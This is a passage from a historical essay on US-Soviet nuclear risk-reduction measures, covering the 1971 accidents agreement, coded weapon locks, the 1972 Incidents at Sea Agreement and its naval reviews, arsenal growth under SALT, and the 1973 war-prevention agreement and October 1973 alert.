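Within minutes American sensors pick up the missile. The American officers know that Moscow has not announced a launch under Article 4. That makes the missile more alarming, but it also helps them work out what to ask. Article 3 obliges Washington to report what it has seen. The report is useful even though the missile is Soviet, because a frightened local commander may not have told his superiors, and the American message could be how the Soviet leadership finds out. Article 5 also gives Washington a reason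 to explain any precautions it takes, so if American bombers take off, the president should say why.

All this has to happen in the roughly thirty minutes before the warhead lands. Sending and translating a hotline message could take eight minutes, as it did on 6 June 1967. If Soviet leaders need twelve minutes to learn what happened and agree on a text, the president gets their explanation twenty minutes after launch and has ten minutes left. His officers can check part of it, since a lone missile fits an accident much better than an attack. But the agreement does not require him to believe the explanation, and has no provision for what the two governments should do after the explosion.

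The duties would work better in a slower emergency, when no missile is in the air and the other side has time to confirm what it is told. If a weapon exploded at an American bomber base, American officials might know quite soon that it was their own. The United States would probably put forces on alert until they were sure, and Soviet observers would see the alert without knowing its cause. If the United States told the Soviet Union within the first hour that the weapon was American, it could prevent the kind of mistake that Article 5 addresses.

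### What the agreement leaves out

Neither government could inspect the other's safeguards. The agreement does not define a safe weapon, so the two sides could comply with Article 1 while using very different locks, procedures and standards for choosing crews. It also does not require them to share information about their safeguards, and the consultations in Article 7 take place only "as mutually agreed".

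The agreement does not require notification of accidents that carry no risk of war. If a fire in a depot damaged a warhead and scattered plutonium over nearby fields, but nobody thought a nuclear explosion possible, the owner could keep the accident secret. Engineers on the other side, who might have a similar warhead in a similar depot, would then learn nothing from it. The government that had the accident also decides whether the risk of war was large enough to report, and it is likely to be embarrassed, worried about its secrets, and inclined to think it has the situation under control.

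These omissions made the agreement easy to accept. An inspector checking that a Soviet warhead could not go off by accident would have seen how the Soviet Union built and guarded its warheads, and both sides had refused to reveal that kind of information in 1958. So the governments agreed to tell each other about failures, but not to share their methods for preventing them.

The State Department's account of the agreement does not mention any notices sent under it. This is only weak evidence that none were sent, because most hotline correspondence from after 1967 is not readily available and neither government had much reason to publicize its nuclear accidents. But without a documented emergency in which the agreement helped, the case for it rests on its design.

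The two governments continued to treat the 1971 agreement as binding. In June 1985 they signed a common understanding about it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body set up in 1972 that met regularly to discuss how the arms agreements were working. The understanding is usually described as clarifying that the duty to notify extended to incidents caused by unknown or unauthorized groups, such as terrorists. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, an American official said that this understanding and another about missile defenses "break no new ground". That seems fair, because Article 2 already covered "any other unexplained incident". Still, even after several years of bad relations, both sides thought the old text worth clarifying. Three years later they reaffirmed the 1971 obligations in the preamble to a broader agreement on missile launches, which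 Russian Life (2009) reproduces.

### Letting Moscow learn about coded locks

In 1962, American officials helped the Soviet Union with safeguards by talking publicly about permissive action links. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement did not require this kind of help.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, it blocks a step needed for the weapon to explode. Early versions were fairly simple electromechanical devices with short numerical codes. Later ones sit deeper inside the weapon and can disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock protects against a thief or a disobedient officer, but not against every accident, since a fire or crash can damage a weapon even if no one has the code.

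In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons kept in Europe for use by NATO forces. Some of these weapons were on or near allied aircraft and missiles, guarded by only a few Americans. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. He and his colleagues hoped that Soviet officials would take notice and fit something similar, since a Soviet weapon fired by a rebellious colonel would kill as many Americans as one fired on the Kremlin's orders.

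McNaughton disclosed the idea of the lock but not its design, and the idea alone would not help anyone break into an American weapon. The hotline's one-time tape could be shared just as safely. The Soviet Union later used coded locks too, but it is uncertain how much the American disclosure contributed, since a government so concerned with central control might well have developed them anyway.

The argument against telling Moscow about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, was that better control can make an arsenal more usable. A government that trusts its locks can move weapons out of storage and closer to the front earlier in a crisis. American officials evidently thought an unauthorized Soviet launch was the greater danger. Yet the US Navy kept the locks off its own submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because it feared that a submarine would be unable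 to receive the code when it was needed. Article 1 of the agreement left that decision entirely to Washington.

### When rivals can share safety technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has helped some nuclear powers secure their weapons and refused others, when it would benefit from fewer accidents in all of them. The study compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia after the Soviet collapse, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. The United States shared technology for controlling warheads with the Soviet Union and Russia but withheld it from China and Pakistan.

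Hostility doesn't explain this pattern well. The United States was far closer to war with the Soviet Union in 1962 than with China in the 1990s, and Pakistan was an American partner after September 2001.

Ding looks instead at the technology and the people who would have to transfer it. When a safety device is simple, a general description may be enough for the other country's engineers to work out the rest. When it is complex, much of what engineers know about it is tacit, meaning they learned it by practice and can't easily write it down, so they have to work with the people they are helping. They also risk revealing military secrets. To explain why nobody can bypass a modern lock, an engineer may have to explain how the warhead arms itself, and a rival could use that to build a better warhead or disable an existing one.

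According to Ding, regular technical contact makes the harder kind of transfer possible. Specialists who have met many times know which subjects the others can't discuss. They can look for ways to convey a principle without revealing the design, and they can better judge whether a question is about safety or an attempt at espionage. American and Russian weapons laboratories built up such contacts in the 1990s. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but were more limited, and they broke down at the end of it amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead secrets.

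Ding's argument fits the permissive action links of 1962 well, because the technology was simple enough for McNaughton to explain in a public speech, without working with Soviet engineers. But four cases are too few to separate all the possible causes. The law could also explain what happened with Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and some American officials feared that supplying warhead locks to Pakistan, which is not a recognized power, would break the treaty. China is a recognized power, so its case is better evidence for Ding's argument. Yet the spying allegations both ended the laboratory exchanges and made any transfer to China politically dangerous, and Washington might have refused because of that danger even if the scientists had known each other for years.

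Contact also carries a risk, since each side may learn things in a meeting about locks that the other did not mean to reveal. Governments tend to cut such meetings when relations worsen, which is when they would be most useful. The NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between China and the United States on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially in July 2026, at a center outside Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier. These experts can maintain the relationships that Ding's argument depends on, but only their governments can approve sharing a secret design.

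## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft operating near each other. It also led to annual meetings where naval officers from the two countries went over each other's mistakes. The two countries' weapons engineers did not have such regular contact for another two decades.

The main danger at sea was inadvertent war. In the 1960s, captains deliberately cut across each other's bows, and people feared that one of them would mistake such a maneuver for the start of an attack and open fire.

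### Two collisions in the Sea of Japan

Until about 1960, most of the dangerous encounters took place in the air, because American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes over it, to collect intelligence. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in these encounters. Then the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coast, began sending ships to every ocean.

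David Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement, described how the two navies harassed each other in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet ships shadowed American carriers and got in their way as they launched planes or took on supplies. They also aimed weapons, fired flares and shone searchlights into the eyes of American crews. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had confronted a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962 and later headed the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides took part.

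The American public learned in May 1967 that American and Soviet warships were maneuvering dangerously close to each other. On 9 May a Soviet destroyer joined the American carrier *Hornet* and its escorts, which were exercising in the Sea of Japan. The next morning the American destroyer *Walker* received orders to "shoulder" the Soviet ship, or steer so close that it had to turn away. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), one observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards in two hours, two of them to within fifty feet. At 11:06 the ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The *Walker* lost a radio antenna, and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left dangling in the water.

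On the afternoon of 11 May a second Soviet destroyer tried several times to get past the *Walker* to the carrier. The *Walker* blocked it each time, until the Soviet ship turned across its bow and the two collided. Both ships had small holes above the waterline. Nobody seems to have been hurt on either day.

Each side accused the other of planning to collide, on weak evidence. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signaled that the *Walker* had broken the international rules of the road. The *Walker*'s captain, Stephan McClaren, concluded that the Russians must have written the message in advance. His crew had also noticed that the Soviet sailors had closed their hatches. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, told *Izvestia* that the Americans had lowered fenders to protect their hull before the ships touched. The two navies' ships had been passing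 within yards of each other for two days, so a prudent crew would have prepared for a collision whether or not its captain wanted one.

The Soviet purpose was also unclear. Some American officials suspected a protest against the war in Vietnam. Winkler, following the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, thinks that harassment in seas near the Soviet Union expressed displeasure at Western ships being there at all. But Anatoly Sobolev, the captain of the first destroyer, gave a more practical explanation in a 2005 memoir, which Streifer and Sabitov (2020) summarize in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*. He had intelligence officers aboard who wanted pictures of a new type of American escort, and he had to come within 200 or 300 meters to get them. Streifer and Sabitov also show that his ship was the *Veskii*, which the US Navy had misidentified for decades as the *Besslednyi*.

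The collisions immediately became a public quarrel. *Soviet, U.S. Ships In New Collision* (1967), a wire report in the Michigan Daily, said that Washington had sent strongly worded protests for the second day in a row. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, suggested giving American captains guidance that allowed them to use their weapons. Gorshkov replied that it was easy to imagine "what might happen if warships were to begin shooting at each other".

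### From the American proposal to the signing

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968, in March according to the Federation of American Scientists and on 16 April according to Winkler's 1996 paper. An American destroyer had already hit a Soviet freighter in the Sea of Japan on 31 January, while at least five Soviet ships were watching American task groups, according to the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (1968). On 25 May a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The Soviet government still did not take up the offer.

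On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry told the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, Boris Klosson, that his government was ready to talk about incidents at sea. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had crossed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and the carrier had struck it, killing two Soviet sailors. Klosson wondered whether the collision had prompted the offer, but Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy reacts so quickly. Klosson also thought Moscow might want to make a friendly gesture after three weeks of holding an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. Winkler thinks this explains the timing of the decision but not the decision itself.

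A better clue to the Soviet motive came from a conversation in Leningrad in October 1971, during the first round of talks. An American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, met a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and told him that the navy had grown faster than its supply of experienced officers. It had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties who knew the weapons, but their superiors worried about their judgment and ship handling. The captain said this was why the Soviets had invited the Americans.

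Winkler adds other Soviet motives. The merchant fleet had grown from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and Western navies could easily interfere with it. The navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and an agreement would make it the only one with a direct relationship to its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders emphasize that by 1970 each country had ships and aircraft watching the other's coasts and fleets, so the Soviet Union had as much reason as the United States to want its observers left alone. They judge that fear of escalation probably mattered most, since a collision between two ships could draw in others nearby faster than either government could react.

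All of this is plausible, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Americans. Congdon recalled the Leningrad conversation twenty years later, and Redden and Saunders rely on the same conversation. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, justifiably complains that Winkler interviewed nearly everyone who mattered on the American side but used almost no Russian sources.

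To prepare for the talks, the US National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study, due on 8 March, of the military and intelligence factors, the law of the sea and the interests of allies. That month Zumwalt told a Senate committee that in a conventional war with the Soviet navy "we would lose". He wanted money for ships, and the prospect of talks did not reduce the number he wanted.

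Under Secretary of the Navy John Warner led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. He returned with a provisional text that met the main American aims, partly because the Soviets had agreed to postpone discussing aircraft flying near other aircraft. Warner's instructions did not allow him to discuss that subject, and he expected Moscow to insist on it before approving anything. Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, favored continuing the talks but wanted to be sure a second round would protect American "operational and intelligence interests". A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked officials to study the Soviet demand and to say whether the talks should produce an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments.

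The two sides chose an agreement between governments but left the navies to run it. The delegations finished their work in Washington in May 1972, and Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov in Moscow on 25 May, during President Nixon's visit. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the first limits on nuclear arms, from the same summit, overshadowed the agreement.

### The rules and the omissions

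The international rules of the road already covered how ships should avoid each other, and the crews of both the *Walker* and its opponent had quoted them in 1967. In broad terms, when two ships are on course to collide, one must hold its course and the other must give way. This works when both captains want to get past, but a captain who wants to obstruct another ship can exploit the rules by placing his own ship where the other has to turn.

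The agreement therefore repeated the duty to obey the rules of the road and added rules against the obstruction itself. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the articles. Ships near the other side's formation must not hinder its movements and must stay well clear of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship conducting surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not endanger or embarrass the ship it is watching. Neither side may simulate an attack, launch objects toward a passing ship or light up its bridge. Aircraft must approach ships and other aircraft with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Each side must also warn mariners and pilots, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that could endanger them.

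Under these rules, Sobolev could still have followed the *Hornet* in 1967 and photographed its escorts from a distance, but he would have had to stay out of the formation. The *Walker* would have had no good reason to block him and would also have had to keep clear. Both navies could sign the agreement because it still allowed spying.

The agreement set no specific distance for "well clear", although the Soviet delegation wanted a fixed minimum. A fixed distance would appeal to a navy worried about nervous young captains, because a captain can read it off his radar and both sides can cite figures in any later dispute. The Americans refused, partly because they did not want to set a precedent for the international negotiations on the law of the sea. They also thought they would lose more intelligence than the Soviets would. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports, where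 anyone could walk aboard and look around. Soviet ships were much less accessible, so the US Navy depended more on observing them up close at sea.

This relative-gains argument prevailed. The Soviet navy settled for the vaguer wording and proposed fixed distances again at later meetings, without success. Some of the Americans involved later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been an honest attempt to deal with a real problem. But the final text does cover aircraft approaching other aircraft, so Moscow got at least part of what Warner had been unable to discuss the previous October.

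Submarines were an even more sensitive subject. In *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the retired American admiral William D. Smith writes that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. The agreement only requires surface ships to show a signal when they are exercising with submarines below. This is probably because keeping an agreed distance from another submarine, or signaling its movements, would reveal a submerged submarine's position, and most of its value lies in being hidden. The agreement therefore had no rules for encounters between the vessels that carried much of each side's nuclear force and whose crews had the most trouble seeing each other.

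The agreement also left out merchant ships at first, except for the general rules of navigation. Gorshkov had complained for years about American warplanes buzzing Soviet cargo vessels, and Moscow had some reason to fear worse. Kissinger later wrote that in the spring of 1972, after North Vietnam's offensive, the administration considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. The first annual review, held in May 1973, led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. The two sides signed it in Washington on 22 May.

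### How a complaint reached the other navy

Before 1972, a complaint about a Soviet destroyer went from the State Department to the Soviet embassy, and usually to the newspapers as well. Under the agreement, such a complaint went through the naval attaché, the officer who represents his navy at an embassy. At the annual review, which Washington and Moscow hosted in turn, the two delegations took up whatever the attachés could not settle.

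Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review, told his delegation not to brag, not to hunt for secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. Winkler reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his stay telling people how honest Weinel was.

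The arrangement had a harder test in April 1980, four months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan. The US Navy sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch a Soviet antisubmarine exercise in the Barents Sea. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April and twice more later that month. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. The next review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, thought about postponing it.

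Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, credits a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, with changing the decision. Cifrino argued that a postponement might let Moscow claim that the United States had broken the agreement, which the two sides would then have to renegotiate. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with this kind of complaint. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule and raised the *Harlan County*, but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were hurt and kept saying that it was not their navy that had invaded Afghanistan. When they came to Washington the following year, their hosts took them to a home and garden store in Virginia.

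Admirals can admit mistakes in a private meeting more easily than foreign ministers can in public. In 1967 the two governments publicly accused each other within days, and neither could then concede anything without appearing to back down. According to Winkler, Soviet officers at the reviews sometimes admitted that their ships had been at fault. Smith similarly attributes the speed of the original negotiation, which took two sessions of nine days each, to naval staffs holding practical discussions away from political attention. Lynn-Jones made the point in the title of a 1985 article, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

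Because the review meetings were kept quiet, outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts, and the participants had good reason to speak well of the meetings. The Soviet navy in particular valued them for more than safety. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought his own side saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet navy believed the agreement set it apart from the other Soviet services. If so, the prestige that looked like a small relative gain for the Soviet navy also gave it a reason to keep to the agreement.

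### The search for Flight 007

Fear of war was already high in 1983 when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet, west of the island of Sakhalin on 1 September. Soviet ships then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The 1972 agreement applied to this interference, though it had no bearing on the decision to shoot down the jet.

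The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". He said the Soviet ships stopped. At the review the following May, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation open about its navy's conduct and eager to repair the damage.

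Both men were American participants, and Moscow may have had other reasons to call off its ships, such as the outrage abroad over the shooting. Still, the agreement let Foley point to a text that the Soviet navy had signed and wanted to keep. Otherwise he would have had to argue about who was entitled to do what near Sakhalin.

### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

The agreement helped much less when the two governments disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be somewhere. It covered only the high seas. From 1979 the United States ran a program of sailing warships through waters where it thought other countries claimed too much control. Under this program, it sent the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* close to the Crimean coast in February 1988, and two Soviet ships bumped them.

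Pentagon officials conceded that the American ships were inside the twelve-mile zone that the Soviet Union claimed, but said they were exercising the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters if it does no harm there. The Soviet Foreign Ministry summoned the American ambassador the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter*. The two governments were again arguing through diplomats and newspapers, much as they had in 1967.

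The 1988 bumping, which Pedrozo treats as an exception to a good record, is better evidence that a rule about keeping well clear cannot settle a dispute over whether a ship has the right to be there. The Soviet captains hit the American ships because their government wanted those ships to leave. In 1967 the *Walker* and the Soviet destroyers had been in each other's way, but neither navy had denied the other's right to sail in the Sea of Japan.

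The naval channel helped nonetheless. At the review that summer, McKinney reports, a Soviet admiral called the American passages "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right in those waters. Only the governments could make that bargain, but Mustin had argued for the American concession after hearing the Soviet complaint in private.

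### Counting the incidents

Most accounts agree that incidents became rarer after 1972, and the usual figure is a fall from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo gives this figure, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. But Pedrozo doesn't say what counts as an incident, who counted them or which year had 100. He also dates the *Walker* collisions to 1968 instead of 1967, a small error that doesn't add confidence in a figure he took second-hand.

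Winkler's own lists are quite different. According to Bogart, in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, they include some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, which is not a dramatic change. Both rates are far below 100 a year, so Winkler cannot have been counting the same things as McVadon's source.

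The two lists are not comparable with each other either. The earlier one includes encounters with aircraft and ships of Soviet client states, and some of its entries are planes shot down with their crews. The later one includes the Chinese navy and many years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The agreement also gave captains a reason to report dangerous passes, since an admiral could raise them at the next review, so the later figures may include minor episodes that nobody would have recorded in 1965. A count taken from newspapers would instead understate later incidents, because the navies now kept their complaints out of the press.

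Even if incidents did fall by about 60 percent, the agreement may not have caused the whole decline. Redden and Saunders report that incidents dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, when the United States had expressed concern but there was no agreement. Other Soviet considerations may also have played a part. Incidents rose again in 1970, the year of a Soviet exercise with more than 200 ships. If the starting figure of 100 comes from 1970 or 1971, it reflects a peak, and some decline would probably have followed without the agreement.

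Fewer meetings at sea cannot easily explain the early fall in incidents either. The Soviet navy was still expanding in the 1970s. In October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo finds no serious incident between them. If a larger fleet meant more encounters, the risk in each one fell by more than the number of incidents did. To use invented numbers of encounters, if 1,000 produced 100 incidents before the agreement and 2,000 produced 40 after it, incidents fell by three fifths but the risk in each encounter fell by four fifths. Around 1980, fewer encounters start to become a more plausible explanation, because the Soviet navy was then keeping more of its strength near home to protect its missile submarines.

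Détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, is a more serious rival explanation for the decline in incidents. It helped to produce the agreement, and it could have reduced harassment even without one. But détente was over by 1980, and if it alone explained the decline, harassment should then have returned to its earlier level. Some harassment did return, as the crew of the *Harlan County* found. Yet in 1983 John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said the agreement had "worked very well", and two years later he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was building a fleet of nearly 600 ships to fight the Soviet navy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its good conduct.

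Lehman also described how the agreement worked. When a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. When the Soviet side objected to how American fighters closed in on its bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. If Lehman's account is correct, the agreement caused part of the decline in incidents, because both navies changed specific practices in response to complaints. The published figures don't show how much of the decline it caused.

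## Weapons growth and war scares, 1963 to 1983

The agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1972 left both governments free to build any nuclear weapons they wanted. The totals below are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen from the Nuclear Notebook series, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The last column comes from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) and covers only strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to hit the other superpower's homeland.

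| Year | US warheads, all types | Soviet warheads, all types | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 608 |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | 2,550 |
| 1983 | 24,099 | 35,804 | 9,242 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 10,212 |

The American figures are reliable. The official counts in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) are about 800 to 1,400 lower for these four years but follow the same trend, peaking at 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates, and the last one is doubtful. It is 5,803 higher than the estimate for 1985, although the total had grown by fewer than 2,000 in each of the previous five years. The compilers probably switched to a different method or different information. NTI's *Russia Nuclear Overview* puts the Soviet peak at about 40,000. Even by that lower estimate, the Soviet arsenal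 grew more than ninefold after the hotline agreement.

### What the warhead totals hide

The United States stayed in the arms race even as its total number of warheads fell, retiring short-range and older weapons while adding long-range ones. According to NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, American strategic warheads rose from about 7,100 in 1963 to 13,113 in 1983. Over the same period, the explosive power of the whole American stockpile fell by two thirds, from 15,977 megatons to 5,232.

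Much of this change came from missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The first American missile of this kind, the Minuteman III, went on alert on 19 August 1970 with up to three warheads. In March 1971, six months before the agreement on nuclear accidents, the submarine *James Madison* left on patrol with missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and its largest missile eventually carried ten as well.

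Missiles that carried several warheads made a first strike look more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all its missiles to destroy 500 silos. With three warheads per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The side that strikes first can then expect less retaliation, so an attack can seem worthwhile to a government even when it is less sure that an alarm is real.

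Accuracy had the same effect. Engineers measure it by the radius of the circle in which half of a missile's warheads land. If that radius equals the distance at which the explosion would destroy a silo, one warhead has a 50 percent chance of success. Halving the radius raises the chance to 94 percent, because the chance of failure falls from 0.5 to 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. Doubling the destructive distance instead would take a bomb eight times as powerful, because that distance grows only with the cube root of explosive power. An arsenal could therefore lose two thirds of its megatons and still become more threatening to the other side's silos.

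The two sides kept different shares of their forces ready to fire. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States kept about two thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert, including nearly all its land-based missiles and 30 percent of its bombers. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes, but it kept no bombers on alert and only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea. Because most Soviet missile submarines were in port, a Soviet leader who feared a surprise attack had more to lose by waiting than an American leader did.

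### What SALT left open

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, the part of the first SALT accords that covered offensive weapons, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Launchers were easier to limit because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. It also left out bombers and missile accuracy. The Soviet Union kept its lead in land-based launchers, about 1,600 to 1,054, and the United States kept its lead in warheads, so each side could tell its public it had done well.

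The two countries then competed in the areas they had left unrestricted. Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,843 in 1974 to 9,242 in 1983. The second SALT treaty, signed in June 1979, limited missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never approved it. Both sides said they would respect its ceilings anyway. The United States took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service in September 1985 to stay below one of them, whereas the hotline and notification agreements never required either side to give up a submarine.

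Even the treaties that limited weapons had large gaps. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms agreements have traditionally ignored short-range weapons and stored warheads, and have not required countries to destroy warheads.

### The broad promise of June 1973

On 22 June 1973 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. It was far more ambitious than the agreements on accidents and incidents at sea, because it set rules for the two governments' foreign policy rather than procedures for specific events, such as an unexplained blip on a radar or a destroyer approaching a carrier. Under Article II they were to refrain from threatening or using force against each other, each other's allies or anyone else, in circumstances that might endanger peace. If a situation anywhere seemed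 to risk nuclear war, Article IV required them to "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" (United Nations, 1974).

Brezhnev had originally wanted the two countries to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Washington refused and bargained for weaker language, because NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. According to the State Department's account, published with the text of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Article VI left alliance obligations and the right of self-defense untouched. That exception covered most situations in which the two countries might have fought. Kissinger later called the agreement only "marginally useful", according to Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

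### October 1973

The test came four months later, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. By the time Kissinger negotiated a cease-fire in Moscow, Israeli forces were close to surrounding Egypt's Third Army beside the Suez Canal. The cease-fire took effect on the evening of 22 October. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how Kissinger had already let the Israelis know that they could take a little longer, assuring Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight, while he was flying home. He meant a few hours, but the Israelis kept advancing until they had trapped some 20,000 Egyptian soldiers.

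Brezhnev protested over the hotline. Then, at 9:35 p.m. Washington time on 24 October, Ambassador Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter for Nixon. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the cease-fire together. If the Americans refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

Nixon, distraught over the Watergate scandal, had gone to bed, and his advisers did not wake him. Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials met in the White House from about 10:40 p.m. Admiral Moorer pointed out that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that Moscow had stopped its supply flights to Egypt, perhaps to free the planes for troops. At 11:41 p.m. Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON III, which put nuclear units on their highest peacetime alert. The reply to Brezhnev reached the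 Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., six hours after the alert order.

*The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this an overreaction to an overreaction. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's discussions, recalled that Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about unilateral steps, to put pressure on Washington. Nobody in the Politburo meant to send troops or expected the Americans to respond militarily. The Americans misread the halt in the supply flights. Kissinger told a Chinese envoy the next day that the threat had been a bluff, but years later he said he had not seen it as one. His colleague William Quandt thought Brezhnev was bluffing and wanted "to teach him a lesson".

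Soviet documents opened since then support the same conclusion. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes the work of a historian who read them and found bad crisis management but no plan to undercut the United States. Citing declassified CIA briefings, JTA reported another possible cause of the alert, a Soviet ship suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. This suspicion may have added to the alarm, but accounts of the night's meeting focus much more on Brezhnev's letter and the Soviet airborne forces.

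This was the kind of danger of inadvertent war that the June agreement addressed, but the agreement did little to help. Its first important use was as an accusation, when the American reply cited Article II to warn Brezhnev that acting alone would break his promise. Kissinger and Dobrynin spoke several times by telephone, which could be called the urgent consultation that Article IV required, but they had been talking that way throughout the war. Consultation also could not work well while Washington was concealing that it had helped to loosen the cease-fire, which was the reason for the Soviet complaint.

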